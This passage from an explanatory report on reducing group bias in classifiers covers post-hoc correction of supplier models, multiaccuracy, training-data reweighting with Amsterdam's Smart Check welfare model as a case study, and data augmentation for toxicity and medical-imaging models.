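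The fifth failure involved a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) that predicted school results. The gap grew from 23.5 to 36.3 points because Narla had chosen the thresholds on the model's training data. The model had almost memorised those records and classified all of them correctly, so its scores for them were a poor guide to its scores for new students. With thresholds chosen on records held back from training, the gap fell to 0.7 points. The same change reversed the failure in the middle row of the table. A buyer could unknowingly make this mistake by setting thresholds on cases the supplier had used for training.

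The evidence that correcting small gaps does harm is weaker. It comes from four models and two sets of loan data, and the three gaps that widened grew by only 0.1, 1.1 and 2.2 points. More seriously, one corrected model in the farm loan data predicted default for 16–19% of each type of business, up from about 2% before correction, though only 5% defaulted. A buyer has little to gain from correcting a very small gap and should probably leave it alone.

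### Monitoring after the correction

A supplier may update its model without warning, and a correction fitted to the old version may not suit the new one. Narla therefore tested a monitor that measures the gap in positive rates at each check and adds any excess over 11 points to a running total. It raises an alert when the total passes 10. A steady gap of 15 points would add 4 each time and trigger an alert at the third check.

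To test the monitor, Narla simulated a gradual change that moved each corrected model's gap 60% of the way back to its original size. Nine models triggered an alert within the first two checks because the correction had never brought their gaps below 10 points. Five whose gaps had fallen below that limit triggered an alert seven or eight checks after the change began. The other seven never did, including one whose gap briefly reached about 13 points.

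This shows how the monitor works but not how often it would catch a real problem, because Narla chose the size and speed of the change. The alerts are also only as reliable as the measured gaps. At least three of the nine early alerts would disappear if the gaps were measured without tiny groups or if the thresholds were chosen on held-out data.

### Finding and repairing regions of error

A buyer who has the original inputs can do more than adjust scores by group. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, describe a way to learn which kinds of cases a closed model gets wrong and correct those. The buyer first collects an audit set, a sample of cases with reliable answers, and obtains the model's score for each one. An algorithm then does the following:

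1. Subtract the true answer (0 or 1) from each score to get the error.
2. Train a simple model, called the auditor, to predict the error from the inputs. Do this for all cases together, then separately for those the original model classed as positive and as negative.
3. Take the strongest pattern of error that the auditor finds. If it is below a chosen tolerance, stop.
4. Otherwise, lower the scores where the auditor predicts that they are too high and raise them where it predicts that they are too low.
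5. Repeat from the first step, ideally with new audit cases.

The finished correction runs on top of the supplier's model and adjusts each new score. The scores are "multiaccurate" if, for every pattern *c* that the auditor could find, the average of *c* × (*f* − *y*) over all cases is no greater than the tolerance, where *f* is the score and *y* is the true answer.

Suppose a tenth of benefit applicants have irregular earnings. The model gives them an average score of 0.5, but only 20% of them have made a mistake. If *c* is 1 for these applicants and 0 for everyone else, the average is 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.03. With a tolerance of 0.01, the algorithm would correct their scores. But if they made up only 1% of applicants, the average would be 0.003 and the algorithm would leave the same error uncorrected. Protecting small groups therefore requires a stricter tolerance, which takes more audit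 data.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a model that classified faces as male or female. They had trained it on more than 200,000 photos of celebrities, and it was 98.4% accurate on similar photos. They corrected it with 855 photos from a set with a more even mix of skin colours and sexes, then tested it on 415 others. The auditor had no labels for skin colour and no access to the inside of the model. For comparison, they also retrained the model's last two layers on the same 855 photos.

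| Error rate | Original model | Multiaccuracy | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark-skinned women | 39.8% | 12.5% | 6.8% |
| Light-skinned women | 5.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Dark-skinned men | 1.0% | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| Light-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Everyone | 9.9% | 3.9% | 2.2% |

Most of the disparity disappeared because the model became more accurate for women. The test set contained only about 90 dark-skinned women. Multiaccuracy reduced errors in this group from about 35 to 11, while retraining reduced them to 6. But multiaccuracy did better than retraining when the audit set was very small.

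Men's error rate rose from 0.7% to 3.2%, and it also rose in a test on another set of photos. The method's "do no harm" guarantee is weaker than its name suggests, because it allows a group's error rate to triple, plus a further margin. The researchers call this bound very pessimistic, but a buyer should still check error rates for the groups that the original model served well.

The method also worked on tabular data. Kim and colleagues used 3,017 audit cases to correct a model that predicted people's incomes, without giving the auditor data on race or sex. The overall error rate fell from 19.3% to 14.7%, and it fell for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Separate models for these four groups, trained on the same audit cases, had an error rate of 19.7%. Because multiaccuracy can be applied without knowing each new person's group, it may avoid some of the legal problems of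 group-specific thresholds. The buyer still needs group data to test the result.

Multiaccuracy can repair only errors that the auditor can detect from its inputs. If those inputs contain nothing that separates honest irregular earners from mistaken ones, the auditor can correct only the average score of the two groups together.

*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a related correction method that Meta already uses on hundreds of its own models. It uses inputs, scores and outcomes to learn where the scores are badly calibrated, and stops when further corrections no longer help on held-out data. In live tests on 27 models, it beat a standard form of recalibration on 24. These tests measured predictive performance, so they show that this kind of correction is practical, but they did not measure whether it reduces gaps in error rates between groups.

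### What the buyer needs from the contract

To use multiaccuracy, a buyer should secure these terms before signing:

- The supplier provides a numerical score for every case and lets the buyer run the model on an audit set.
- The buyer receives the inputs behind each score. This matters most when the supplier collects them itself, as in hiring tests based on online games.
- The supplier says which records it used for training, so that the buyer can keep them out of the audit set.
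- The buyer may store the scores, train a correction on them and change the final decisions.
- The supplier announces every new version in time for the buyer to repeat the audit.

The buyer must find the correct answers itself. For a benefits agency, this means checking a random sample of applications, including ones the model did not flag.

Another correction is possible if the user is allowed to submit altered cases. Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, run each case through the model once for each of two groups and average the scores. An applicant who scores 0.7 as a member of one group and 0.4 as a member of the other receives 0.55. In nine tests, this reduced the gap in positive rates by up to 38% and changed accuracy by no more than half a percentage point. The method works only if the model takes group membership as an input, and it does not remove the influence of stand-ins such as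 postcodes. The simulated college could not have used it because the researchers did not allow altered cases.

Access to probabilities also matters when the classifier is a closed language model. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (Xian, Wan and Zhao, 2025) uses prompts designed to obtain the model's probabilities for different answers, then trains a small fair classifier on those probabilities. This is much harder when the supplier returns only the text of the answer.

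McConvey and colleagues recommend that contracts also include regular audits, penalties when disparities exceed an agreed limit, and a right to retraining when the institution's circumstances change. They warn that a single college has little bargaining power, and that audit rights often achieve little when the system is complex and the supplier does not cooperate. Colleges that buy the same system could negotiate together and share the cost of an audit.

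## Reweighting the training data

An organisation that controls the training data can repair the model instead of adding a filter or guardrail. Reweighting is one of the least intrusive ways to do this, because developers leave every record unchanged and only make some count for more than others during training. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) describes how to choose weights that remove the association between group and outcome.

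### Calculating the weights

Suppose an employer has records of 100 past applicants, 60 from group A and 40 from group B. Its recruiters judged 30 applicants from group A and ten from group B suitable, or 50% and 25%. A model trained on these records will tend to favour group A. To prevent this, developers give each record the following weight:

weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

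Each P is a share of all the records. The numerator is the share that would have this combination of group and outcome if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the share that actually has it. Group B and suitable applicants each make up 40% of the records, so 16% of the records would be suitable applicants from group B if group and outcome were unrelated. The actual share is 10%, so these records get a weight of 0.16/0.10 = 1.6.

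| Group and outcome | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, suitable | 30 | 0.8 | 24 |
| A, unsuitable | 30 | 1.2 | 36 |
| B, suitable | 10 | 1.6 | 16 |
| B, unsuitable | 30 | 0.8 | 24 |

The weighted share of suitable applicants is now 40% in both groups (24 of 60 and 16 of 40).

Most training procedures search for the model with the lowest total penalty for its errors. The weight multiplies the penalty for each error, so rejecting a suitable applicant from group B counts as 1.6 errors and accepting an unsuitable one as 0.8. If a procedure can't handle weights, developers can resample the records instead, copying some and dropping others until the four combinations have the sizes in the last column.

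Reweighting has much the same effect as setting a separate threshold for each group. Without weights, an applicant from group B with a one-in-three chance of being suitable should score 0.33. The weights make each suitable applicant from group B count twice as much as an unsuitable one, which raises that score to 0.5. In group A, they lower the score of an applicant with a 60% chance from 0.6 to 0.5. For an ideal model that can tell the groups apart, reweighting and then using a threshold of 0.5 is therefore equivalent to keeping the old scores and using thresholds of 0.6 for A and 0.33 for B.

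Kamiran and Calders wanted the model to use group membership only during training, partly because an organisation may be legally accountable for decisions that consider it. Such a model can score a new applicant without knowing their group. But it can shift one group's scores relative to the other's only through features that differ between them, so it only approximates a separate threshold for each group.

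Whether reweighting corrects an error depends on why the recorded outcomes differ. In the earlier example of uneven checking, both groups make 200 mistakes per 1,000 applicants, but the agency's records show only 100 for group A. Reweighting would bring both recorded rates to 15%, which is below the true rate of 20% but equal across the groups, as the true rates are. If the recorded difference is real, reweighting makes the scores too high for one group and too low for the other, so they are no longer calibrated.

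### What the weights do not guarantee

*Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) confirms on three standard datasets that reweighting makes the positive rates in the training data exactly equal across groups. The trained model may still have unequal error rates, and it may not even select equal shares of new applicants from each group.

Suppose the employer's features say less about the abilities of applicants from group B. The reweighted model might produce these results for 100 new applicants with the same mix of groups and outcomes:

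| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants recommended | 21 of 30 (70%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Unsuitable applicants recommended | 3 of 30 (10%) | 7 of 30 (23%) |
| All applicants recommended | 24 of 60 (40%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| All applicants recommended, with weights | 34% | 34% |

The model appears to treat the groups alike only when the records are weighted, and weights exist only in training. Without them, group B has a lower true positive rate, a higher false positive rate and fewer recommendations. Records with the same group and outcome all have the same weight, so weighting can't change a given model's true or false positive rate in either group. It can only make training produce a different model, which still can't use information that the features lack.

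Kamiran and Calders measured accuracy and the gap between groups in the rate of positive predictions, but not gaps in error rates. In American census data, a decision tree's rate of high-income predictions was 16.5 percentage points higher for men than for women, and deleting the column for sex left the gap at 16.7 points. In a test where the model could use each person's sex, a form of resampling that mainly copies and drops borderline cases reduced the gap to 3.3 points and lowered accuracy from 86.1% to 84.3%. Plain reweighting kept accuracy high but gave a worse trade-off between accuracy and disparity.

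Developers apply the weights before training, so they can use them with almost any kind of model. However, methods of this type often lack strong guarantees about how much accuracy the final model will lose, according to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026).

Some newer methods choose the weights differently. *FairReweighing* (2025) weights the training data for models that predict a number instead of a category, and aims for a counterpart of equalised odds. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) finds that how much weights developed by an evolutionary search help depends on the fairness objective. Weights designed for equal positive rates may therefore not help developers who care about false positive rates.

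### Amsterdam's welfare model

The city of Amsterdam used reweighting on Smart Check, a model that screened applications for welfare benefits. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, find problems in a larger share of those it investigated, and avoid bias. Its investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes.

Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and analysed its results. Smart Check computed a score from 15 features and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The features included the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses, but not sex, nationality or age. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

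Those investigations were a poor sample of ordinary applicants. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. The city also admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation.

The first version of the model produced these results:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
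| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongful flags as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongful flags as a share of all flags | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants were at a disadvantage on the first three measures, but on the last, a flag was more likely to be wrong for a Dutch applicant. The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it decided to equalise wrongful flags as a share of all applicants in each group, which it called the false positive share. This measure is also practical because a tester can calculate it without finding out which unflagged applications contained mistakes.

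But the false positive share understates the disparity between honest applicants. The published rates imply that about 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch applicants in these data merited investigation, so only about 40% of non-Dutch applicants could be wrongly flagged, compared with 53% of Dutch applicants. As a result, although the false positive share was 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants, the false positive rate was 1.7 times as high. Even if the city had made the shares equal on these data, an honest non-Dutch applicant would still have been about 1.3 times as likely to be flagged as an honest Dutch one.

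The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also checked its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

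The city reweighted the training data by nationality to correct the model. A positive label counted against the applicant, so the developers gave less weight to non-Western applicants who merited investigation and more to those who did not. They did the reverse for Western applicants.

In testing, reweighting made the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants almost equal. The model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in the city's internal tests. According to the city's public description in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

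The weights adjusted only for nationality, however. The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and this gap, which the city had not checked for, grew after reweighting. The gap in the share of flags that were wrong also grew, an example of the conflict between fairness criteria. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that the model might still discriminate against people in several groups at once, such as migrant women.

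### Why the bias reversed in the pilot

In a mid-2023 pilot, Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants, the reverse of the first model's bias. It also led to more investigations than before, and its flags were barely more likely to be right than caseworkers' flags. The city stopped the pilot in November 2023, after spending an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy.

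The excess of flags is easier to explain. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, and the training data make this plausible. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or about 1.27 to 1, in data where half the cases merit investigation. Suppose new applicants resemble those in the training data, except that only 7% merit investigation. The odds then fall to 1.27 × 0.07/0.93, or about 0.1 to 1, a probability of about 9%. Kamiran and Calders' weights would not correct this, because they leave the overall share of positive cases unchanged.

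The city could have raised the threshold to reduce the number of flags, but a low threshold doesn't by itself explain why the bias changed direction. There are several possible explanations, all of them guesses:

- The weights may have overcorrected. Developers fitted them to old investigations, and the relation between nationality and mistakes may have been different among applicants in 2023. This could explain the reversal by nationality, but the weights did not target sex.
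- The people judging the cases may have applied different standards. The pilot's bias ran in the same direction as the caseworkers' earlier bias, which could mean that human judgement influenced the result. It could also be a coincidence.
- Chance may have played a part, especially in the gap between men and women. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A rate 22% higher would be 12.2% for women, and the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −1 to 5 points. If the rate for men were 20%, the interval would only just exclude zero.

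The data are also somewhat uncertain. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on confidential records and returned only totals. The officials could not recreate the original split between training and test data, and their figures for the reweighted model differed somewhat from those in the city's bias report, although the overall findings were similar.

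The case is therefore weak evidence that reweighting caused the new bias, but it strongly suggests that a successful test on old records was not enough. The city could have run the reweighted model on current applications without acting on its flags, as it had done with the first version. It could also have checked a random sample of unflagged applications to measure misses and false positive rates.

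The bias continued after the pilot ended, because the city went back to caseworkers who had wrongly flagged more women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, pointed out that returning to caseworkers was also a decision. The city has promised a report on human bias in the process but postponed it several times.

### Reweighting compared with other methods

An older but unusually broad comparison supports reweighting as a reasonable first attempt. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested 17 methods on eight tasks, such as predicting income, reoffending and credit risk. It used seven kinds of model for each task and repeated every test 50 times.

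On average, the methods significantly reduced disparities in 46% of cases and significantly worsened predictive performance in 53%. How often they reduced disparities depended heavily on the measure. They narrowed the gap in positive rates in 59% of cases and in true positive rates in 52%, but in overall error rates in only 24%.

Chen and colleagues also asked whether the gains in fairness justified the loss of performance. They compared each method with a deliberately crude one that replaces a random part of a model's predictions with the more common outcome in the data. This narrows most gaps because more people receive the same answer regardless of group, so a useful method should achieve a better balance between fairness and performance. Across all methods, both got worse in 25% of cases. Reweighting did best, improving both in 27% of cases and achieving a better balance than the crude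 method in another 50%, but it made both worse in 12%.

Reweighting did less well on error rates than a post-processing method designed for equalised odds. These are the two methods' average ranks among the 17, where a lower number is better:

| Measure | Reweighting | Post-processing for equalised odds |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in positive rates | 5 | 6 |
| Average gap in true and false positive rates | 5 | 4 |
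| Gap in true positive rates | 7 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 4 | 9 |

Chen and colleagues did not compare the methods at equal levels of disparity, so the post-processing method's low rank for accuracy doesn't contradict Cruz and Hardt's results for group-specific thresholds.

Newer studies also find benefits, but not always large ones. *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (2025) tested models on data with simulated biases. When the models were trained on a fixed dataset, reweighting ranked second for fairness in 9 of 16 cases. However, the improvements were small, clear gaps remained, and predictive performance fell in every scenario. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) used artificial records designed to protect privacy. Such records can add to the disparities in the original data. Changing the training data removed much of both the original and the added disparity,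 and reweighting reduced accuracy less than the other two methods of changing the data that were tested.

### When fairness does not carry over

In most of these comparisons, the training and test cases came from the same source. Medical imaging is a harder test because a hospital may use a model trained on another hospital's patients.

In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston to detect three conditions or the absence of any finding. The journal version appeared in 2024 as *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. The researchers used ordinary training, methods that gave more weight to underrepresented groups, and methods that removed information about age, sex or race from the model's internal representation of the image.

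These methods worked on other X-rays from the same Boston collection. With ordinary training, for example, the share of enlarged hearts that the model missed differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. Several methods closed this gap with similar overall performance. But among models that predicted the absence of any finding, those with smaller gaps in error rates tended to have larger gaps in calibration.

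Yang and colleagues then tested the models on X-rays from Spain, Vietnam and other parts of the United States. Models that performed well in Boston usually performed well on these images too, but fairness was much less consistent. The researchers examined 16 combinations of a diagnostic task and a patient characteristic. In five, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In another three, fairness in Boston was only weakly related to fairness elsewhere.

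A gap between groups can appear without any change to the model. Yang and colleagues trained a model in the ordinary way on X-rays from Stanford, in California, and used it to identify patients with no sign of disease, so a false positive was a sick patient classed as healthy. At Stanford, the false positive rates for men and women differed by only 0.1 points. On the Boston X-rays, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women but only 0.8 for men, which left a gap of 3.2 points.

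Across 42 tests on outside data, Yang and colleagues got smaller gaps on average by choosing models whose internal representations contained the least information about patients' demographics than by choosing models with the smallest gaps on the original data. This method is useful when a developer has no data from the new hospital, but an average result doesn't guarantee that the model will treat patients fairly at any particular hospital. Removing demographic information can also be a mistake when it is medically relevant, as sex is for breast cancer.

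Later evidence confirms that local testing matters, although this evidence concerns overall performance more than fairness. A systematic review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found that models lost up to 24% of their specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly clear, on outside data. Training on data from several centres helped. According to the review, outside validation and local testing are essential before clinical use. A hospital that tests a model locally can also compare each group's error rates before the model affects any patients.

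## Adding training examples for badly served groups

Reweighting only makes existing records count for more or less. If the records contain very few harmless comments about gay people, or very few scans of women over 80, heavier weights make the model depend more on those few. Data augmentation adds the missing examples. Developers have several ways to do this:

| Method | What developers add | What it can repair |
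|---|---|---|
| Collecting | New real cases from the group, with fresh labels | Almost any gap in the data, including patterns the old records never contained |
| Swapping identity terms | Copies of existing sentences with, say, "Muslim" changed to "Christian" | A learned link between a term and the label |
| Adding harmless mentions | Ordinary sentences that contain the term | False positives that the term triggers |
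| Generating | Synthetic text or images | A shortage of examples, if the synthetic ones are realistic |

Collecting new examples is the most powerful method and usually the most expensive. Swapping group names in existing sentences is cheap, and it breaks the link between group and label by design, because every version of a sentence has the same label. But some swaps make no sense ("Atheists fast during Ramadan"), and others don't suit the country where the classifier will be used. For example, *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025), which uses swapped sentences to train and test classifiers, treats some groups, such as Sikhs, as irrelevant to hate speech in Dutch society.

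### Teaching a classifier that "gay" is not an insult

The method of adding harmless mentions comes from *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018). The researchers, who worked at Google's Jigsaw unit, had trained a classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to detect toxic comments, meaning rude or disrespectful ones likely to drive people out of a discussion. It gave unreasonably high scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". Slides published by Data Council show a score of 0.82 for "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today."

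The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but 0.5% of all comments. In the test data, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had the same share, about 370 toxic comments and 270 harmless ones contained the word, so 58% of comments containing "gay" were toxic, six times the overall rate.

To bring that share down to 9.6%, developers would have to add about 3,200 harmless sentences containing the word. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 sentences for all the affected terms together. They took the sentences from Wikipedia articles and assumed they were harmless. A check of 1,000 confirmed this for 99.5%. They also matched the sentences by length. Toxic comments tend to be short, so a classifier that saw only long harmless sentences about gay people might still have treated short ones as abuse.

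A simple classifier that multiplies the evidence from each word shows how this changes the errors. Before the addition, "gay" multiplies the odds that a comment is toxic by about 13. Afterwards it multiplies them by about 1, so the other words decide. The error rates in this table are invented:

| Comments containing "gay" | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic, in the training data | 370 | 370 |
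| Harmless, in the training data | 270 | 3,470 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 6% |
| True positive rate | 95% | 80% |

The true positive rate falls too, because the word had also raised the scores of abusive comments. For a classifier this simple, adding the examples works like raising the threshold for comments that contain the word. A neural network may do better because it can learn from the new sentences which contexts are harmless.

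Dixon and colleagues tested their network on 77,000 sentences made from templates, such as "I hate all ..." and "I am a ... person, ask me anything", filled in with different identity terms. They measured how far each term's false positive rate was from the overall rate and added up the differences. After they added training examples for the badly served groups, this total fell 29%, from 74.13 to 52.94. The same total for false negative rates fell from 36.73 to 30.73, and performance on ordinary comments hardly changed. When they added 4,620 random sentences from Wikipedia instead, the false positive total rose to 77.72, so the content of the added sentences mattered, not just their number.

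This is a good result for so few sentences, but about 70% of the unevenness in false positives remained. The templates are also much simpler than real comments, and encyclopedia articles are a poor guide to how people talk about themselves online.

### When the labels are wrong

Adding harmless sentences helps when the labels are correct but the mix of examples is skewed. Dialect is a harder problem because annotators often misjudge it. Research has found that annotators rate tweets in African American English as less offensive when told about the dialect.

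In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), Zhou, Sap and colleagues tested whether automated methods could remove this bias from a classifier trained on a widely used set of tweets. To make the classifier rely less on dialect, one method trains it alongside a second model that receives only the dialect, then discards the second model. Another keeps only a third of the training data, and its most successful version kept the tweets that were hardest for a model to classify.

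Zhou and colleagues also tried correcting the labels. They took tweets written in African American English that annotators had labeled toxic and used the language model GPT-3 to rewrite them in the English more typical of white Americans. If a classifier classified the rewritten tweet as harmless, they changed the original's label to harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels.

| Version | False positive rate, African American English | Flagged, white authors | Flagged, African American authors | Gap |
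|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.8% | 7.2% | 12.6% | 5.4 points |
| Trained to ignore dialect | 16.1% | 7.5% | 12.6% | 5.1 points |
| Hardest third of the data | 13.7% | 6.4% | 11.7% | 5.3 points |
| Corrected labels | 12.7% | 6.9% | 10.6% | 3.7 points |

The last three columns come from a separate set of tweets by people who had stated their race. Those tweets had no toxicity labels, so the gap measures bias only if both groups write toxic tweets equally often, as Zhou and colleagues assume.

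The two automated methods barely changed the gap between authors, even though filtering reduced false positives on the dialect. Correcting 12% of the toxic labels reduced the gap by about a third. The correction was crude, and the researchers agreed with only 84% of 50 sampled changes. They warn against using automatic translation this way in practice and recommend hiring annotators who speak the dialect. The false positive rates are uncertain because the test labels contain the same kind of mistakes.

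Augmentation would have made these mistakes worse, because a paraphrase of a wrongly labelled tweet keeps the wrong label. Ten paraphrases of each of the 954 tweets would have added thousands more mislabelled examples to the training data. Developers should therefore check the labels before augmenting the data.

A repair can also reduce errors on one kind of comment while increasing them on another. When Zhou and colleagues trained the classifier to rely less on swear words, its false positive rate fell from 64.7% to 43.7% on tweets with swear words, but rose from 10.2% to 14.0% on tweets that mentioned a minority identity inoffensively.

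### Emotion classifiers and current language models

Similar errors affect classifiers that identify emotions. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, tested several on 875 tweets from Los Angeles. For tweets with many features of African American English, they used only labels from African American annotators who were fluent in it. Among tweets that expressed no anger, SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, wrongly classified 60% of those in African American English as angry, compared with 25% of the others.

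The study included Latimer, a GPT-based model tuned on more inclusive data. Its makers used folk tales, oral histories and grassroots publications from around the world. The table compares it with GPT-4o-mini, a general model. Each figure is the error rate on tweets in African American English divided by the rate on the other tweets, so 1 would mean no disparity.

| Error | GPT-4o-mini | Latimer |
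|---|---|---|
| Detecting anger that is absent | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Detecting disgust that is absent | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| Missing joy | 4.0 | 3.5 |

Latimer's disparities are smaller but still large, and the sample is too small to draw firm conclusions from the differences. Folk tales and oral histories are also unlike tweets, so this is a weak test of what better-matched data could do. The labels may matter more, because on joy, anger and disgust the models agreed more with annotators who did not speak the dialect than with those who did. Tweets labelled by fluent speakers would address that directly.

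Models newer than GPT-4o-mini still react to identity terms. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) took hateful sentences and changed only the group they attacked. This changed Hy4's verdict on 10.5% of the sentence templates, DeepSeek's on 6.2%, GLM's on 2.2% and MiniMax's on 0.9%. Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than otherwise identical statements about other groups. One statement it missed was "I really can't stand women like you."

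Dixon and colleagues' remedy would probably make this worse, since adding harmless sentences about women would train the model to treat mentions of women as safe. Developers would need to add correctly labelled hateful sentences about women instead. They therefore have to know which error affects a group before they choose which examples to add.

### What synthetic examples contribute

A generator that learns only from the existing records may not give the model any new information. Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, show that with unlimited data and a perfect generator, adding synthetic examples is equivalent to reweighting. In practice, synthetic examples can do better than reweighting by filling in combinations of features that are missing from a small sample. A generator already trained on other data can also add outside information.

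Ma and colleagues compared the two approaches in simulations with unequal numbers of positive and negative cases in two groups. They made the synthetic examples by blending similar real ones. "Balanced" means every combination of group and outcome counted equally. "Tuned" means an algorithm tried different amounts for each combination and tested them on real data it had held back.

| Training data | Gap in true positive rates |
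|---|---|
| Unchanged | 28 points |
| Balanced by reweighting | 24 points |
| Balanced with synthetic examples | 21 points |
| Tuned reweighting | 17 points |
| Tuned synthetic examples | 14–15 points |

Choosing the right number of examples to add helped more than using synthetic examples instead of weights. Even fully balanced training data leaves a gap between groups if one group's positive cases look more like negative cases than another group's do.

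Synthetic images can contribute more because image generators learn from huge outside collections. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) adapted an image generator to produce chest scans of patients of a chosen sex and age, with or without COVID-19. They trained classifiers to detect the disease and scored them for ten groups defined by sex and age, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

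| Training data | Average score | Worst group's score |
|---|---|---|
| 58,499 real images | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| A balanced subset of them | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| All the real images mixed with 40,000 synthetic ones | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 500 real images mixed with 40,000 synthetic ones | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| 40,000 synthetic images first, then 585 real ones | 0.81–0.83 | 0.52 |

The order of training made a large difference. When the researchers mixed a few real images with many synthetic ones, the synthetic images dominated and the classifier learned their flaws. Training on the real images last corrected some of those flaws.

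The result in the last row relied on more real data than it appears to, because the generator was trained on 62,829 other real scans. The researchers never trained a classifier directly on those scans, so some of the improvement may come from the extra real data. The generator also depicted age poorly. A separate model recognised the requested age group in only about a third of the synthetic images, compared with the fifth expected from guessing.

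Results for chest X-rays are more modest. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) reports that pretraining on synthetic images reduced the gap between groups from 0.051 to 0.038 in one collection, but only from 0.110 to 0.104 in another. The uncertainty intervals overlap widely in both. Performance rose in every group, so the narrower gaps did not come from making the model worse for any group.

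Too much synthetic text can also harm a classifier. *PSK@EEUCA 2026* (2026) describes a classifier for abusive chat in the game World of Tanks. The classifier's developers used a language model to paraphrase examples of the rarer kinds of abuse. The classifier worked best when paraphrases made up 5% of its training data. At 7–10%, it began to learn the quirks of the synthetic text. This test covered types of abuse rather than groups of people, but paraphrases of a minority's speech carry the same risk.

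### Oversampling and balanced subsets

Developers can try balancing their existing examples before generating new ones. They can oversample, drawing rare examples more often during training, or use a balanced subset, discarding common examples until every combination of group and outcome is the same size. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared the two methods on several datasets, including one of 269,038 online comments. They divided the comments into four sets, based on whether a comment was toxic and whether it mentioned an identity, then measured accuracy in the set where the classifier did worst.

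| Training data | Accuracy in the worst set |
|---|---|
| All comments | 61.3% |
| Oversampling, all four sets equal | 72.0% |
| Balanced subset, all four sets equal | 71.8% |
| Oversampling, toxic and harmless equal | 67.5% |
| Balanced subset, toxic and harmless equal | 51.2% |

The smallest set contained 12,731 comments, so cutting all four sets to that size kept only 19% of the data. Training on this subset still worked as well as oversampling, and Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying subsets first because training is faster and more stable. Oversampling shows the model the same few examples repeatedly. According to *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024), this can make performance collapse in long training runs, probably because the model overfits those examples.

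The last row shows the risk of balancing only the outcomes. Toxic comments mentioned an identity more often than harmless ones, and discarding most of the harmless comments raised the share of identity-mentioning comments that were toxic from 16% to about 61%. That probably made the classifier more likely to treat a mention as a sign of abuse. It can't be the whole explanation, because oversampling to the same balance improved the result. Losing so many harmless examples probably contributed too.

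Developers can instead retrain only the last layer of a neural network, the part that turns its internal features into a decision, which takes less computation. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) found that this works mainly when the retraining data are better balanced between groups than the original data. Developers then need group labels only for the retraining data, which is a smaller set.

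Balancing is a sensible first step when the data contain enough varied examples of each group, but it cannot add a phrase, a dialect feature or a type of scan that the data lack.

### Supplying what the model lacks

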